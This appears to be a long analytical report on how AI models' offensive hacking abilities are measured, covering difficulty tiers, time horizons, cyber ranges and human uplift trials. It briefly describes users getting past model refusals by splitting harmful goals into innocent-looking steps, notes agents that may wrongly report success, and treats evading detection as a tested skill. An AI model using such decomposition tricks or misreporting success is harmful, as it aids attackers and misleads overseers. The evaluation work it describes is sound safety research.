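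Amazon's threshold is worded most like the tiers. Someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking is roughly on the border between technical non-expert and apprentice. For that person, a model's score on apprentice tasks matters less than its score on practitioner and expert tasks, which they couldn't solve alone. If a well-elicited model failed nearly all the harder tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Amazon would have a reasonable case that the model was below its threshold. If the model solved most of them, the company would still need to know whether such users could get the same results with it. The obvious next test would be to give people with that background some practitioner tasks, half of them with the model and half with only publicly available tools.

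## Whether tasks hard for people are hard for models

Reviewers place a challenge in a tier by judging how hard it would be for a person. For the tiers to describe models too, a model's success rate should fall with each harder tier, and the tasks within a tier should be about equally hard for it. Otherwise, a high score on the expert tier might overstate the model's ability, because the model could have solved tasks that are hard only for people.

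If a model did better on expert tasks than on practitioner tasks, the tier averages would show this exception to the pattern. But a model could always solve one expert task and always fail one apprentice task while its averages still fell with each harder tier. Only results for individual tasks would show that. The Institute mostly publishes averages for whole tiers, so the clearest evidence comes from other test sets.

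### Success by grade

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges at Google DeepMind. They graded the challenges by expert judgement and by comparison with public tasks:

| Grade | What the task requires | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following simple orders | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common vulnerability that isn't particularly well hidden | 6 of 8 (75%) |
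| Medium | Several steps, such as combining vulnerabilities | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Hard | Combining different kinds of insight, with a difficult implementation | 0 of 12 |

Success falls with each higher grade, as expected. The grades are also close to the Institute's, since the researchers treated easy tasks as apprentice work and the two higher grades as work for practitioners or experts. Gemini 2.0 Flash is far weaker than current models, so its scores are out of date, but their order across the grades is still informative.

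The model's results on individual tasks followed the difficulty grades less closely. It succeeded on 66% of its attempts at one medium task, finding and exploiting a known flaw in a published web-server package, but on only 40–50% of attempts at four of the easy tasks. Because the flaw was already public, the model may have read about it in training, which reviewers thinking of a human solver would probably not have considered. Rodriguez and colleagues also list a hard task that the model solved on 10% of attempts, which conflicts with their total of zero hard tasks solved. Even one solved task out of 12 would be a lower rate than in the medium grade.

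The model also did better at some kinds of work than others, solving 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection and covering tracks but only 6.25% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues think this is partly because avoiding detection rarely took a long series of exact commands. The model often got small details wrong, such as an option for a command-line tool, and one mistake in a long series could be enough to fail. A human professional corrects such mistakes easily, so a reviewer would be unlikely to grade a task as harder because of them.

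Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) contains apparent reversals between whole grades. Meta gave four open-weight models ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, whose grades reflect how quickly people solved them in competitions. These counts are calculated from Meta's percentages:

| Model | Easy tasks solved, of 14 | Medium, of 18 | Hard, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 0 | 1 |
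| Qwen3-Coder | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Code World Model | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the four models solved a larger share of the hard tasks than of the medium ones. Meta may be right to suggest that some hard tasks suit models better than some medium ones, but each of the three solved only one hard task, so regrading a single task would remove this pattern. The fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, solved no hard tasks, possibly because it sometimes gave general advice instead of attacking the target.

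Models have also improved on easier tasks before harder ones. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives average scores for the best models of each period on the company's private challenges. Scores on easy and medium tasks rose steadily over 18 months, while scores on hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached about 60% by late autumn. Together with the DeepMind results, this is fairly good evidence that human grades put tasks in the right order of difficulty for models on average, but much weaker evidence about how hard any particular task is for them.

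### First-solve times and timed experts

Grades are a coarse scale, so researchers also measure difficulty by how long people take. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used first-solve time, which is how long the first team in a competition took to solve a challenge. First-solve times for its 40 tasks ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Of the tasks with first-solve times up to 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one of the eight models tested. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes.

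Such a clean break suggests that human time predicted difficulty for models very well in 2024, but the setup probably contributed to the break. Each model had one attempt, could take only 15 actions and could see only its last three steps. Those limits would stop a model on almost any long task, even a simple but tedious one. But the slowest task, Robust CBC, is hard for more than its length. It takes several separate insights about cryptography, and no model could complete it even with hints.

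The 11-minute limit no longer holds. According to Irregular, Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, although some later results cover only part of the task set.

First-solve times are a flawed measure of difficulty even for people. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* points out that teams choose when to start a challenge, so the clock may run while nobody is working on it. The time may also include waiting for a slow program to finish, and some competitions attract stronger teams than others. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, also acknowledges that these times come from the fastest team, not a typical expert. A model measured against them will seem to handle only very short tasks.

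UK AISI has timed experts itself on over a third of its narrow tasks, and avoids most of these problems there. Its scale is weakest for the six longest tasks, which take eight to 12 hours, because it has only a few human timings for them.

### How a time horizon is fitted

From these times and a model's scores, the Institute calculates a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability. METR, a research non-profit, does the same for software work. The usual method has four steps:

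1. Run the model on every task and record its success rate.
2. Plot the success rates against human time, on a scale where each equal step doubles the time.
3. Fit a smooth curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones.
4. Read off the time at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate.

A common choice of curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the value of t at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is then h × 4^(−1/β).

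UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as they resembled the tasks in its suite. The model would succeed half the time on 64-minute tasks if the slope β were 1, and on 256-minute tasks if β were 0.5. These slopes are invented, but they show that models with the same 80% horizon can have very different 50% horizons.

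The slope also shows how well human time predicts a model's success. When the curve is steep, the model solves nearly every task below a certain length and almost none well above it. A flat curve means the model fails many quick tasks and solves many slow ones, so length is a poor predictor of success. UK AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. Publishing the slope next to each horizon would show how common these exceptions are.

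Some of the fall in success on longer tasks may also come from the token cap, which stops models on the longest tasks first.

### Doubling times and the top of the scale

In November 2025, the Institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, whether it used a success rate of 50% or 80%. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, using the 80% horizon. Over a year, an eight-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and a 4.7-month doubling time multiplies it by about 5.9. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

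Other estimates are similar. UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's data. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports roughly five months for hacking tasks, based on an earlier study that used one attempt per task and human times that Peters estimated largely with AI assistance. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

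The studies agree much less about how long a task models can do. Peters estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people six minutes. Lyptus put the figure at about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, from early 2026. Going from six minutes to three hours in about eight months would require task length to double every seven weeks, far faster than either study found, so much of the difference must come from the choice of tasks and the way the researchers estimated human times. The task lengths are hard to interpret without those details, but the speed of progress seems fairly robust.

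Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went far beyond the Institute's trend. Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If that was typical of the trend, doubling every 4.7 months would have raised the horizon to only about 45 minutes by April 2026. But the Institute found that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the Institute removed the cap.

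The method stops working when a model rarely fails. If a model solves nearly every task up to 12 hours, the curve never drops to 80% within the range of the tasks, so there is no way to tell from the data where it would. UK AISI says that success rates without the cap are so high that it can't calculate a horizon at all.

Six tasks are also a small sample. Suppose a model can solve 80% of all tasks of this length and never solves the others. It would solve all six tasks in a random sample about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). A perfect record therefore doesn't rule out an 80% horizon of about eight hours, but the true horizon could be much higher.

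It's unclear whether the two models mark a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The jump probably wasn't specific to the Institute's tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend.

The Institute had only two cyber ranges in May 2026, too few to estimate time horizons. Strong models can still get different results on its newer ranges. In December, the Institute reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run.

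### Irregular's difficulty scores

Timing people is expensive, so Irregular developed SOLVE, a scoring system that doesn't require it. A reviewer who knows the solution rates four components of a challenge from 0 to 10: analysing the code, finding the vulnerability, developing the exploit, and any specialist knowledge needed, such as cryptography. A formula combines the ratings into an overall score that stays close to the highest of them.

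| SOLVE score | Who could usually solve the challenge |
|---|---|
| 0–3.9 | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | An experienced security researcher |
| 7.0–8.9 | An expert |
| 9.0–10 | Someone with top skills in the field |

The 2024 joint tests left unstated how reviewers reduced a task's ratings to one tier. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which extends the system to longer attacks, publishes its formula. For a single step of an attack that needs n abilities with scores c₁ to cₙ, it is:

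step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

A step that scores 3.0 on exploit development and 1.9 on staying hidden, with nothing else required, gets 3.2. If both scores are 3.0, the total is 3.7. The result depends mostly on the hardest ability, but a second one of similar difficulty still raises it. This avoids the main problem with averaging.

Irregular compared SOLVE scores with results for 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in first-solve time, both measured on logarithmic scales. The scores therefore matched difficulty for people well in this small sample, but the comparison doesn't test whether they predict what models find hard. Irregular says it is unclear, even in theory, whether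 difficulty is similar for people and models, and warns that the two may diverge significantly in future. SOLVE+ scores difficulty for people because difficulty for models is a less established concept.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* explains how to turn scores at several difficulties into one level for a model. The tester plots success against difficulty, chooses a threshold such as 10%, and finds the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. If the share of tasks solved is used as a proxy for the success rate, a 10% threshold puts Gemini 2.0 Flash between DeepMind's medium and hard grades, while a 50% threshold puts it between easy and medium. In the Institute's terms, the model could be roughly a practitioner or only an apprentice, depending on the threshold.

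The method also works best when success rates never rise as tasks get harder, which Irregular describes as the typical pattern. But Qwen3-Coder's success rate on Cybench drops below 10% on medium tasks and rises above 10% again on hard ones, so the threshold doesn't give one clear level. Mythos Preview's curve, by contrast, never crosses the threshold, because the model scored far above 10% in the Institute's expert tier.

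### Years of experience and hours of work

The tiers measure difficulty in years of experience, and the time horizon measures it in hours of work. A task can be high on one scale and low on the other. Searching thousands of server records for one suspicious login might take all day but need very little training. A cryptographer might notice in five minutes that a program reuses a number its encryption should use only once, while a beginner could study the same code for a week and miss it.

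The two kinds of difficulty probably also affect models differently. Models are trained on far more text about cryptography than any person could read, so a task that takes people years of study may not be especially hard for them. For years, models were weak at long tasks. If a model gets each command right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete 30 commands in a row about 55% of the time, and 100 commands about 13% of the time. For such a model, an expert task that needs one clever idea and five commands could well be easier than an apprentice task that needs a hundred simple commands. Newer models recover from mistakes much better, so length is probably less of an obstacle now.

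SOLVE comes closest to separating specialist knowledge from the labour of reading a lot of code. It scores each separately, although its overall score combines them.

The Institute's results suggest that years of experience and hours of expert work don't match well as measures of difficulty for the strongest models. Mythos Preview averaged 73% in the expert tier in April 2026, with 50 million tokens per attempt. In the results published in May, it completed every attempt at the six longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If both results came from the same version of the model and the same tasks, all its failures in the expert tier were on tasks that should take an expert less than eight hours. The May results may come from a newer, stronger version, which could explain part of the difference, but the longest tasks were evidently not the hardest for the model.

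The Institute could settle the question by publishing each task's tier, how long it takes people, and each model's success rate on it, without describing the tasks. Anyone could then check whether the tier or the time better predicted which tasks a model failed.

When a model solves a long task that needs little expertise, it saves an attacker work that they could have done themselves or hired someone to do cheaply. Solving a short task that needs ten years of experience could give a beginner something that no amount of extra time would have produced. A time horizon would rank the long task higher, even though the short one is better evidence of uplift for a beginner.

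## Single challenges compared with complete attacks

Even the Institute's longest narrow task is a single problem on a small system built for it. Someone who wants to steal a company's research has to find out what is on its network, work out which machines matter, collect passwords and move from one computer to the next until they reach the data. A model could be good at each of these jobs separately and still fail to complete them all in order.

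### What a capture-the-flag challenge leaves out

In February 2025, Ghanem explained why the Institute was moving from single challenges to ranges. Most challenges use only Linux servers, while company networks have many Windows machines. A typical challenge also has only a handful of containers (sealed-off software environments sharing one computer) on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other. A contestant can therefore find everything on the network with one quick scan.

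Such a small network contains few false leads and needs little reconnaissance, the slow work of finding out what is there. Ghanem explained that much of this work is too boring to set for people who hack for fun. But these tasks are probably among the bottlenecks most worth measuring.

The goal is different too. A contestant only has to find a string, while a thief has to get the data out without losing it, and a saboteur has to know how the computers connect to the equipment they control. Contestants also work without anyone watching them. Ghanem said the first thing to check was probably whether a model could avoid being caught by monitoring, but challenges with good monitoring were very hard to find.

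Designers could add a monitor or some decoy machines to an ordinary challenge, but the Institute mostly built ranges from scratch. Existing ranges didn't suit it. Many are designed for training and steer the trainee towards one weakness. Programs that automatically generate ranges assemble attack routes from stock parts, so they rarely produce a coherent trail, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. Ghanem suspected that good ranges were scarce because the people able to build them were busy defending real networks.

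Irregular went through a similar change. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that recent models had solved most of its single tasks, including those rated hard, but that no model had solved any of its new scenarios, which are inspired by real attacks. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model has since solved one of these scenarios, where OpenAI's earlier models had failed.

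### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Institute's first two ranges were a corporate network called The Last Ones and an industrial control system called Cooling Tower. Industrial control systems are computer systems that run physical equipment.

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine milestones, involving stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering as well as exploiting weaknesses. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but the model has to get through both office and industrial systems.

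The Institute's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated that The Last Ones would take a human expert 14 hours. The Institute has since raised the estimate to roughly 20 hours, and the reason for the change is unclear.

Some steps take much longer than others. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours. The first 22 steps therefore average about 16 minutes each, and the last ten about 48 minutes.

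AISI gives each flag in a range a tier, but it's hard to know what that tier means for one step in a chain. In a single challenge, the solver knows there is a weakness and roughly where to look, whereas in a range the same weakness could be on any of 20 machines, and the attacker may not realise they need it. If the reviewer imagined a solver already looking at the right machine, the tier would be too low for someone who had to find that machine.

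The tiers of an attack's steps don't determine the tier of the whole attack. An apprentice who could do each of 32 steps separately might still lose track of what they had found or spend days on the wrong machine. If one step were expert-level, an apprentice would probably stop there, even if the other 31 were easy. A list of each step's tier, in order, would be very useful for judging uplift, because it would show where someone at each level would need help. The Institute's posts on the ranges give steps and milestones, but not the tier of each step.

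### Results on the two ranges

The paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Models got up to 59% further with ten times as many tokens, which required no particular skill from the person running them. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past three.

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones two months later. UK AISI then received a newer version, which also finished Cooling Tower:

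| Model | The Last Ones, average steps | The Last Ones, full solves | Cooling Tower, full solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1.7 with 10 million tokens | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 9.8 with 10 million tokens, 16 with 100 million | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Not stated | 3 of 10 | None |
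| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Not stated | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Models completed full attacks in runs of up to 100 million tokens. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and UK AISI later reported three.

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would solve three or fewer runs out of ten about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be equally good at The Last Ones. But the newer version is probably stronger, since it also solved a range that the first failed to solve.

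Models with similar tier scores can perform differently on a range. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.6 in all four tiers, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell from the step counts whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

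### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose a model has the same chance p of completing each step, gets one try at each, and the steps are independent. Its chance of completing n steps is:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

A model with a 95% chance of success at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones would finish only about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). It would need about 96.3% per step to finish 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Under these assumptions, an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the rate of complete attacks. A change that small might barely show in a tier score, which could partly explain why range results jumped so suddenly.

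Real attacks break the assumptions, and it makes an enormous difference how they do so. These cases are invented:

| How the model behaves | Average success per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One try at each step, all independent | 95% | 19% |
| Two independent tries at each step | 95% on each try | 92% |
| Always completes 31 steps, never completes the other | 97% | 0% |
| Completes every step in 95% of runs, none in the rest | 95% | 95% |

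Retries help when a failure was bad luck, such as a mistyped command, but not when the model lacks some piece of knowledge, because it will probably fail in the same way each time. One gap can also affect many steps. A model that doesn't understand how Windows machines check passwords could get stuck at every step that depends on this.

The results for the first version of Mythos Preview don't fit the simple formula very well. The model completed every step in three of its ten runs. At that success rate, the formula implies an average of about 18 steps across all runs and about 12 in the failed runs. The model averaged 22 steps overall, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. It got further before failing than the formula predicts, which suggests that the hardest steps come late. The paper's time estimates also support this.

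For this reason, nobody can reliably calculate a range result from a tier score. Even someone who knew a model's exact success rate on each kind of step would still need to know how often the model could retry and whether its failures had a common cause.

### A network with no planted route

In their early ranges, the Institute's designers planted the weaknesses that made up the attack route, so a model could succeed by finding them, much as in a puzzle. Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in late 2026, has no planted route. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The Institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

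| Model | Full solves | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, because a model that solved the range 78% of the time would have only about a one in twenty chance of such a streak. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The Institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

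Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared the fastest run at breaking into the range, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months people spent building it. That comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

Scores on Irregular's single challenges did little to predict that only GPT-6 Astra would solve Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on the company's network attack challenges and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On vulnerability research and exploitation, they scored 85% and 100%. The comparison is rough because Irregular and the Institute used different tests, and the Institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

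The Zero Energy result is flawed because a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the Institute had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold in the network. The next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

### No one defending the network

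The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no security team watching and responding. Nearly two years after Ghanem's talk, the Institute's published range results still can't show whether a model would get caught.

This matters a lot because a model can retry without risk when nobody is watching. Suppose a model succeeds on half its tries at each of 32 steps. If it can try as often as it likes, it will always finish eventually. But if each try also has a 2% chance of alerting a defender who throws the attacker out, the model completes each step unnoticed with a probability of 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.02), or about 96%, and all 32 steps only about 28% of the time. A more skilled model that needed just one try per step would finish about 52%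 of the time. In an undefended range with a large token budget, both models would score 100%.

The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that avoiding detection is a separate weakness. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it had improved on the other two kinds of challenge. Irregular concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

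This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rating. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. The Institute said its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. The disagreement may be mostly about what "hardened" means. Zero Energy is more hardened than The Last Ones but much less hardened than a bank with a security team on duty all night.

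The ranges also start after the break-in. Ghanem said this was because attackers have many ways to get initial access, and the Institute wanted to know what a model could do next. That is sensible, but an attacker still has to trick an employee, buy a stolen password or get through the company's outer defences. Zero Energy also had no cloud systems, real users or internet connection, and was smaller than most corporate networks. A larger network gives an attacker more possible ways in, but also more to search through.

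In April 2026, AISI said it planned to test models in ranges with active monitoring, software that detects suspicious behaviour on each machine, and defenders who respond in real time. It also planned to track how AI-assisted attacks perform against real systems. It has some experience of this from a two-week exercise in which its staff used several models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. AISI reported finding and fixing several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because staff directed the search, it is better evidence of how models help skilled people than of what models can do alone.

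### What a range adds to the case for replacement

Inferring an attacker's abilities from a tier score requires several premises, and a range mainly strengthens the premise that the tasks cover the attacker's job. Mythos Preview's score in the expert tier showed that it had many of the necessary skills. Its solves of The Last Ones showed that it could also decide which skill to use next, remember what it had found and recover from mistakes over a job that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. The claim that the model can replace an attacker has therefore been tested directly for that part of the job.

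Until April 2026, no model could finish The Last Ones, so it was unlikely that any could do a skilled intruder's whole job.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve cost $168, which is not much of an obstacle even for RAND's lowest level of attacker. But the Institute tested a version with its cyber safeguards off, which is not freely available to the public. According to Thesis9, OpenAI gives a more permissive version only to approved security users and monitors what they do. Anyone can run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately, but in the Institute's tests it did not complete the hardest range.

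The lack of defenders matters more for some attackers than for others. An opportunistic criminal can pick small firms with old software and nobody watching the network, so The Last Ones may be fairly close to the technical part of the crime. The model would still need a way in, and someone would have to turn the stolen data into money. A state agency that wants to read a ministry's email for a year has to stay hidden the whole time. Solving Zero Energy in 15 hours shows impressive technical skill, but it doesn't show that the model could go unnoticed for that long.

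## What people with AI have done in trials and recorded attacks

Researchers use cyber ranges to test what a model can do by itself and trials with volunteers to measure how much it helps people. Recorded attacks add evidence from real criminals and victims, but nobody can check what those criminals would have managed without AI.

### RAND's trial with 157 people

The Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers. In the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, half of the 157 participants could use AI tools and the rest could not. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, asking questions and doing the hacking themselves.

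Participants had eight hours to work through three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. The chains covered four of the nine skill areas that the Institute's reviewers rated in 2024: networks, operating systems, finding vulnerabilities, and exploiting them.

RAND compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The technical group probably spanned the Institute's technical non-expert and apprentice tiers. Some of the novices may have been below the lowest tier, which assumes some technical skill.

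| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points more with AI | 5 points more with AI |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster with AI | 1.4 times faster with AI |
| Completing the harder chains | Nearly all failed, with or without AI | Nearly all failed, with or without AI |

RAND found that the gains in completion were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced differences this large. The novices' gain in speed wasn't significant either.

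A trial of this size can settle little about how much AI helps novices. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 48% of those with AI completed the easiest chain, compared with 30% of those without. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference would run from about −3 to 39 points, so AI might have slightly hindered these novices or more than doubled their success rate. The trial would have needed about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 18 points.

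The comparison between novices and technical participants is even weaker. The two groups' gains differ by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way on similar assumptions. RAND calls this limited evidence that novices gain more, and even that description may be too strong.

The harder chains gave a clearer result. "Nearly all" of the 78 or so people with AI failed to complete one. If all of them had failed, the true success rate for people like them would very probably be below 4%. The actual limit is a little higher, but still low enough to rule out a 2025 chatbot turning most of these people into competent attackers within a day. Smaller gains are still possible, since AI could have helped people get further along a chain without completing it.

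The speed figures include only people who completed a challenge, and AI may have changed who finished. If it helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, those novices would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true gain would be larger than 2.2 times.

### Early help and refusals

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, which combines basic skills with the motivation to keep going. "Execution" uplift would instead help about equally at every step. Someone who has never used a command line may quit at the first error message. A chatbot that explains the message keeps them trying, even if it can't get them through the hard part later.

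The Institute's tiers don't account for this kind of help, because a model working alone has no user to encourage. Onboarding may not produce many more successful attacks in the short run, since most of the people it keeps going will get stuck later. But it could lead more people to try, and RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Refusals slowed people down without stopping them. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least once, and 40% of those people, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on. An open-weight model without safeguards might have helped somewhat more.

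In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues wrote eight tasks that a "script kiddie" might attempt and tested ten AI models on them, all from around the middle of 2025. Script kiddies are low-skilled opportunists who mostly rely on other people's code. The models seldom refused when a user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, though they could often recognise the danger when the researchers asked about it separately.

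In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those who had code from a model got 0.88 steps further on average than those who had only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The difference was statistically significant even though the study had a quarter as many people as RAND's. Counting steps probably helped to detect it, because a count of completed attacks would miss partial progress.

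A second analysis, which compared results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would outperform a random participant without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, the value that would mean no difference.

Weaker participants gained the most, with those below the 60th percentile closing an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this could be regression to the mean, since some people who did badly in one setting were unlucky and would have done better the next time anyway. But the RAND trial's results lean the same way, and both studies suggest that chatbots and model-written code helped novices modestly in 2025.

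### The same challenges with an agent

A month after the trial report came out, RAND published a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

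In the trial, participants had to type the commands the chatbot gave them and report the output back to it, and an early mistake could mislead the chatbot for the next hour. Claude Code runs the commands and reads the output itself.

It would be easy to credit the whole improvement to the switch from chatbots to agents, but the models had changed too:

| | People using a chatbot | An agent with little human help |
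|---|---|---|
| Models of 2025 | RAND's trial: nearly all failed the harder chains | Not tested |
| Models of early 2026 | Not tested | RAND's follow-up: every challenge solved |

At the Institute's estimated rate of progress, the length of task that models could complete would have grown about 2.4 times in the six months between the two sets of models. Better models could explain much of the result, since a small improvement at each step can make a large difference over a long chain. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would show how much of the result they explain.

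Whatever the cause, the follow-up changes how well a tier score predicts uplift. When a novice uses a chatbot, the result depends heavily on the novice, so the model's score when it works alone is a poor guide to what the novice and model will achieve together. If an agent does all the technical work, the novice's result should be close to the agent's own, and the uplift is the difference between what the agent can do and what the novice could do before. Uplift and replacement are then nearly the same, so a test of the model alone is much better evidence of both.

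No novices took part in the follow-up. The RAND researchers who ran the agent had already used these challenges in a trial and could recognise when a process had hung. A beginner might wait three hours for a program that had crashed, or believe the agent when it wrongly reported success. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical people may find Claude Code daunting to install, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain how to install it.

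The targets also had nobody defending them. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need active defenders, and they point out that testing only attacks leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. The researchers treat this as a warning about real systems that a company has only partly cleaned up after an attack. At least one run therefore didn't start from an untouched system, so its time and cost may be too low.

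*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a small study, had a beginner direct an agent. Its main subject was one of its own researchers, who had a systems engineering background but no hacking experience and had never used the agent software. With the agent, the researcher solved four of five competition challenges. Three of those four were fairly easy, with human solve rates between 89% and 100%. The fourth had a human solve rate of 50%, and the one the researcher failed had a rate of 25%, but these last two rates each come from only four contestants.

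An engineer without security training is almost exactly the Institute's example of a technical non-expert. The result fits RAND's follow-up, but one motivated researcher is little evidence of how most beginners would do. A larger trial could randomly assign novices an agent, a chatbot or only a search engine, and compare all three groups with the agent working alone.

### Hack The Box's competition

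Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, has data from far more people. Its NeuroGrid competition in November 2025 lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

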